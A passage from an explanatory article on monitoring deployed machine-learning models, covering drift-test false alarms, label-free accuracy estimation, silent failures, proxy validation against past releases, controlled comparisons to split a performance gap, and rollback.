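With ten bins and a common alarm level of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) gave false alarms on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days when each had 200. This is mostly because chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, with ten bins and 50 records.

Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, had few false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh added on purpose. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, detecting the larger changes on up to 90% of days. The study covers only one data set, though. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables show the same counts with and without it.

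### Estimating accuracy without labels

Since a drift alarm doesn't show how many answers are wrong, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the model's own confidence. Their method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), has two steps:

```
1. On the validation set, choose a threshold t so that
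   share of examples with confidence below t = share of wrong answers
2. In production,
   estimated error rate = share of inputs with confidence below t
```

Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 validation examples wrong, and its confidence on the ten is 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.7 matches the error count, because two examples fall below it. If 4 of 10 production inputs have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 40%. The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong, as long as the two counts match.

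On most of the image and text collections in the study, ATC's estimates were off by less than 6 percentage points on average. When the new images contained subtypes missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog, the best version of the method was off by 7 to 18 points.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. The earlier flu example makes the reason clear. Only 5% of patients have flu, and even a patient with a fever has just a 30% chance of having it, so a simple model predicts "no flu" for everyone and is wrong 5% of the time. Now the share of patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 31%. There are at least two possible explanations:

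- The clinic has started sending some patients without a fever elsewhere. A patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as before, and the model's error rate is 10%.
- There is an outbreak, and 30% of patients have flu. The error rate is 30%.

The unlabelled records are the same in both cases, so a team can't tell from them alone which error rate is right. The team must also know something about the cause of the shift or label some of the records.

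Later work has improved the estimates without removing this limit. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) adds a check for inputs too far from the training data to trust. *MANO* (2024) addresses overconfidence, which can badly distort these estimates. For example, ATC would not work on Apple's on-device model, whose confidence was about 99% whether it was right or wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with predicted ones and calibrates the alarm so that false alarms stay rare even under continuous monitoring.

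*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) trains a small classifier to predict whether a language model's answer is right, based on how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible tokens. It averages these predictions over a group of requests. The researchers first tested it on science and mathematics questions with definite answers, which are easier to score than most of what users ask.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that ATC's estimate was off by about 3 points on one natural shift and about 36 on another. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced the larger error to about 27 points. Without labels, a team can't easily tell whether its own estimate is close or far off, so such estimates are most useful for deciding which outputs people should check first.

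### How often monitors miss failures

Standard software monitoring counts crashes, delays and missing responses, so it records a fluent wrong answer as a success. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents and judged 53% of them "silent", meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check.

That percentage isn't an estimate for deployed systems in general. The incidents come largely from court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, which over-represent severe cases, and failures that nobody discovered are missing from the list. Five of the incidents were failures of the evaluation itself, which are silent by definition in Bajaj's scheme. Without them, the share drops to about 45%.

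Bajaj also cites a simulation from Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), in which an AI system's accuracy stayed at 0.86 to 0.88 while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. Pandey generated five weeks of recommendations, 100 a week, and reduced the number of categories from 20 to 8 and then to 3. The accuracy figures were part of the set-up, so their stability wasn't a finding.

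The simulation does illustrate a real weakness of scoring each recommendation separately. A music service can recommend songs that a listener likes individually and still bore them with the same kind of song all day, but its accuracy score won't fall. Choosing a diversity measure also takes care. Pandey's main measure, the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, fell from 0.200 to 0.030. But *normalised entropy* was slightly higher in the fourth week, with 8 categories, than in the first week, with 20. It measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the categories that remain, so it can miss the loss of the others.

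Pandey also describes failures from real systems, though without figures. In one, a service that supplied customer profiles began to time out, and the software used old or default values instead. The logs showed no errors, but wrong approvals increased for some customers. The team found the cause only by comparing delays in the profile service with changes in the decisions. A monitor that counts incomplete tool responses would have pointed to it sooner.

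### Checking a proxy against past releases

A team can test its proxy by looking back at earlier releases and comparing the change in the proxy with the change in production failures. Here are six invented releases, with both changes in percentage points:

| Release | Change in validation error | Change in production failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
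| 4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 6 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

Validation error fell in all six releases, and production failures fell in four. If failures were equally likely to rise or fall, they would fall in at least four of six releases about a third of the time. The correlation between the two columns is 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.91. The data are compatible with validation error being an excellent proxy for production failures, and also with failures tending to rise as validation error falls.

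Much of the variation in the last column may also be sampling error. If the failure rate is around 1% and the team graded 5,000 outputs from each version, each change has a standard error of about 0.2 points, which could account for about three quarters of the variation. Each release probably changed other things too, such as the system prompt, and the mix of requests may have shifted between releases.

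The releases are also a biased sample. The team shipped only versions whose validation error had fallen, so the table doesn't show what happens when it rises. A team can learn more from its A/B tests, including those of versions it decided not to release. With 30 comparisons, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.8, compared with −0.4 to 0.95 with six comparisons.

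How well offline results predict live performance can differ between products. Yan notes that the online marketplace Etsy found AUC to be a good guide to how often people click, while another study found large discrepancies between offline and live performance.

### Finding the cause by controlled comparison

When production failures are higher than expected, a team can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Suppose it takes 2,000 validation inputs and 2,000 random production inputs and gets these results:

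| System | Inputs | Judge | Failure rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in test software | Validation set | Automatic grader | 2.0% | |
| Model in test software | Production | Automatic grader | 3.5% | 1.5 points from inputs |
| Served system | The same production inputs | Automatic grader | 5.0% | 1.5 points from serving |
| The same served outputs | The same production inputs | People | 6.0% | 1.0 point from the measure |

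The validation score differs by 4 points from the failure rate that people find. Changed inputs account for 1.5 of those points, the serving stack for 1.5 and the automatic grader for 1.0. Williams and colleagues used a similar comparison to separate the effects of changed inputs from those of an unrealistic test environment.

Each step can contain more than one cause. If the team picked this model from fifty candidates because it did best on the validation set, the 2.0% failure rate is probably too low. To check, the team can collect new examples in the same way as the validation set. If the model fails on 2.6% of those, 0.6 of the 1.5 points attributed to inputs came from selection, and the remaining 0.9 came from a difference between validation and production.

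Production inputs can also differ because users have changed or because the software has damaged the data on its way to the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that methods for estimating performance usually make strong assumptions about the source of a change, and studies cases where both causes occur together. A team that has stored the original requests can check for damage by comparing them with what the model received.

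The grader's 1.0 point is a net figure. In this example, people found 26 failures the grader had missed and cleared 6 outputs it had wrongly flagged, a difference of 20 in 2,000. If people can't judge every output, the team can correct the grader's rate using its sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this correction remains unbiased when the true failure rate differs between the labelled sample and the new data, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Several alternatives become biased in that case.

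#### The order of the steps

The split can depend on the order in which the team changes things. Suppose it also runs the served system on the validation inputs and gets a failure rate of 2.5%. If it changes the serving stack first, the result is different:

| | Inputs first | Serving first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to inputs | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Attributed to serving | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

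Both orders are correct. The serving fault adds 0.5 points to the failure rate on validation inputs and 1.5 on production inputs, perhaps because it affects only long conversations and the validation set has few of them. One point of the gap exists only when both causes are present, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention. The average in the last column treats the two causes equally but doesn't predict the effect of fixing one of them. Fixing the serving stack would lower the failure rate on production inputs by 1.5 points, from 5.0% to 3.5%.

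The judge can also interact with the other two causes. Three causes, each present or absent, give eight combinations to measure and six possible orders. Most teams will measure only the combinations that matter for a decision.

#### Sampling error in the split

These samples are also too small to split the gap precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the inputs' share runs from about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The estimate for the serving step is more precise because both systems answered the same 2,000 production inputs. If 40 inputs failed only on the served system and 10 failed only in the test software, the interval for the 1.5 points is about 0.8 to 2.2. With different inputs for each system, the interval would be about 0.3 to 2.7. The team therefore has good evidence that both causes are real but can't tell which is larger.

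The team can also run the test software twice on the same inputs to see how many answers change from random token sampling alone. It can then narrow down the serving fault by replacing the prompt, the sampling code or the type of server one at a time.

### What teams do about it

If users are being harmed, a team will usually roll back first and investigate afterwards. Yan lists easy rollback as one of three essentials for most teams and suggests keeping at least seven earlier versions ready to run. The team should save the affected requests, outputs and settings before rolling back, because it needs them for the controlled comparison.

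A rollback fixes only problems that the release introduced. In the worked example, it would remove the 1.5 points caused by the serving fault if the new release had introduced that fault. It wouldn't help with the changed inputs if the old version handles them just as badly.

To repair the validation set, the team can add a random sample of recent production inputs with fresh labels. It is better to keep known failures in a separate set, because adding 100 of them to 1,000 random inputs with a 3.5% error rate would raise the measured error to 12.3%, which would no longer estimate the error rate users experience. The team can use the separate set to check that old faults haven't come back. Meng recommends storing each failure with the input, language, version, score and review status, and rerunning these cases after every repair.

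If the grader or the metric was at fault, the team can change it and regrade stored outputs from earlier versions, so that old and new rates stay comparable.

The team can also block future releases that show the same problem, as OpenAI said it would do for sycophancy. But every extra check can block a good release by chance. If a release must pass 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 64% of good releases will fail at least one. Teams can rerun a failed check on new examples before deciding, and reserve automatic blocks for serious failures. They also need to keep collecting new cases from production, because developers will tune later models until they pass the old ones.
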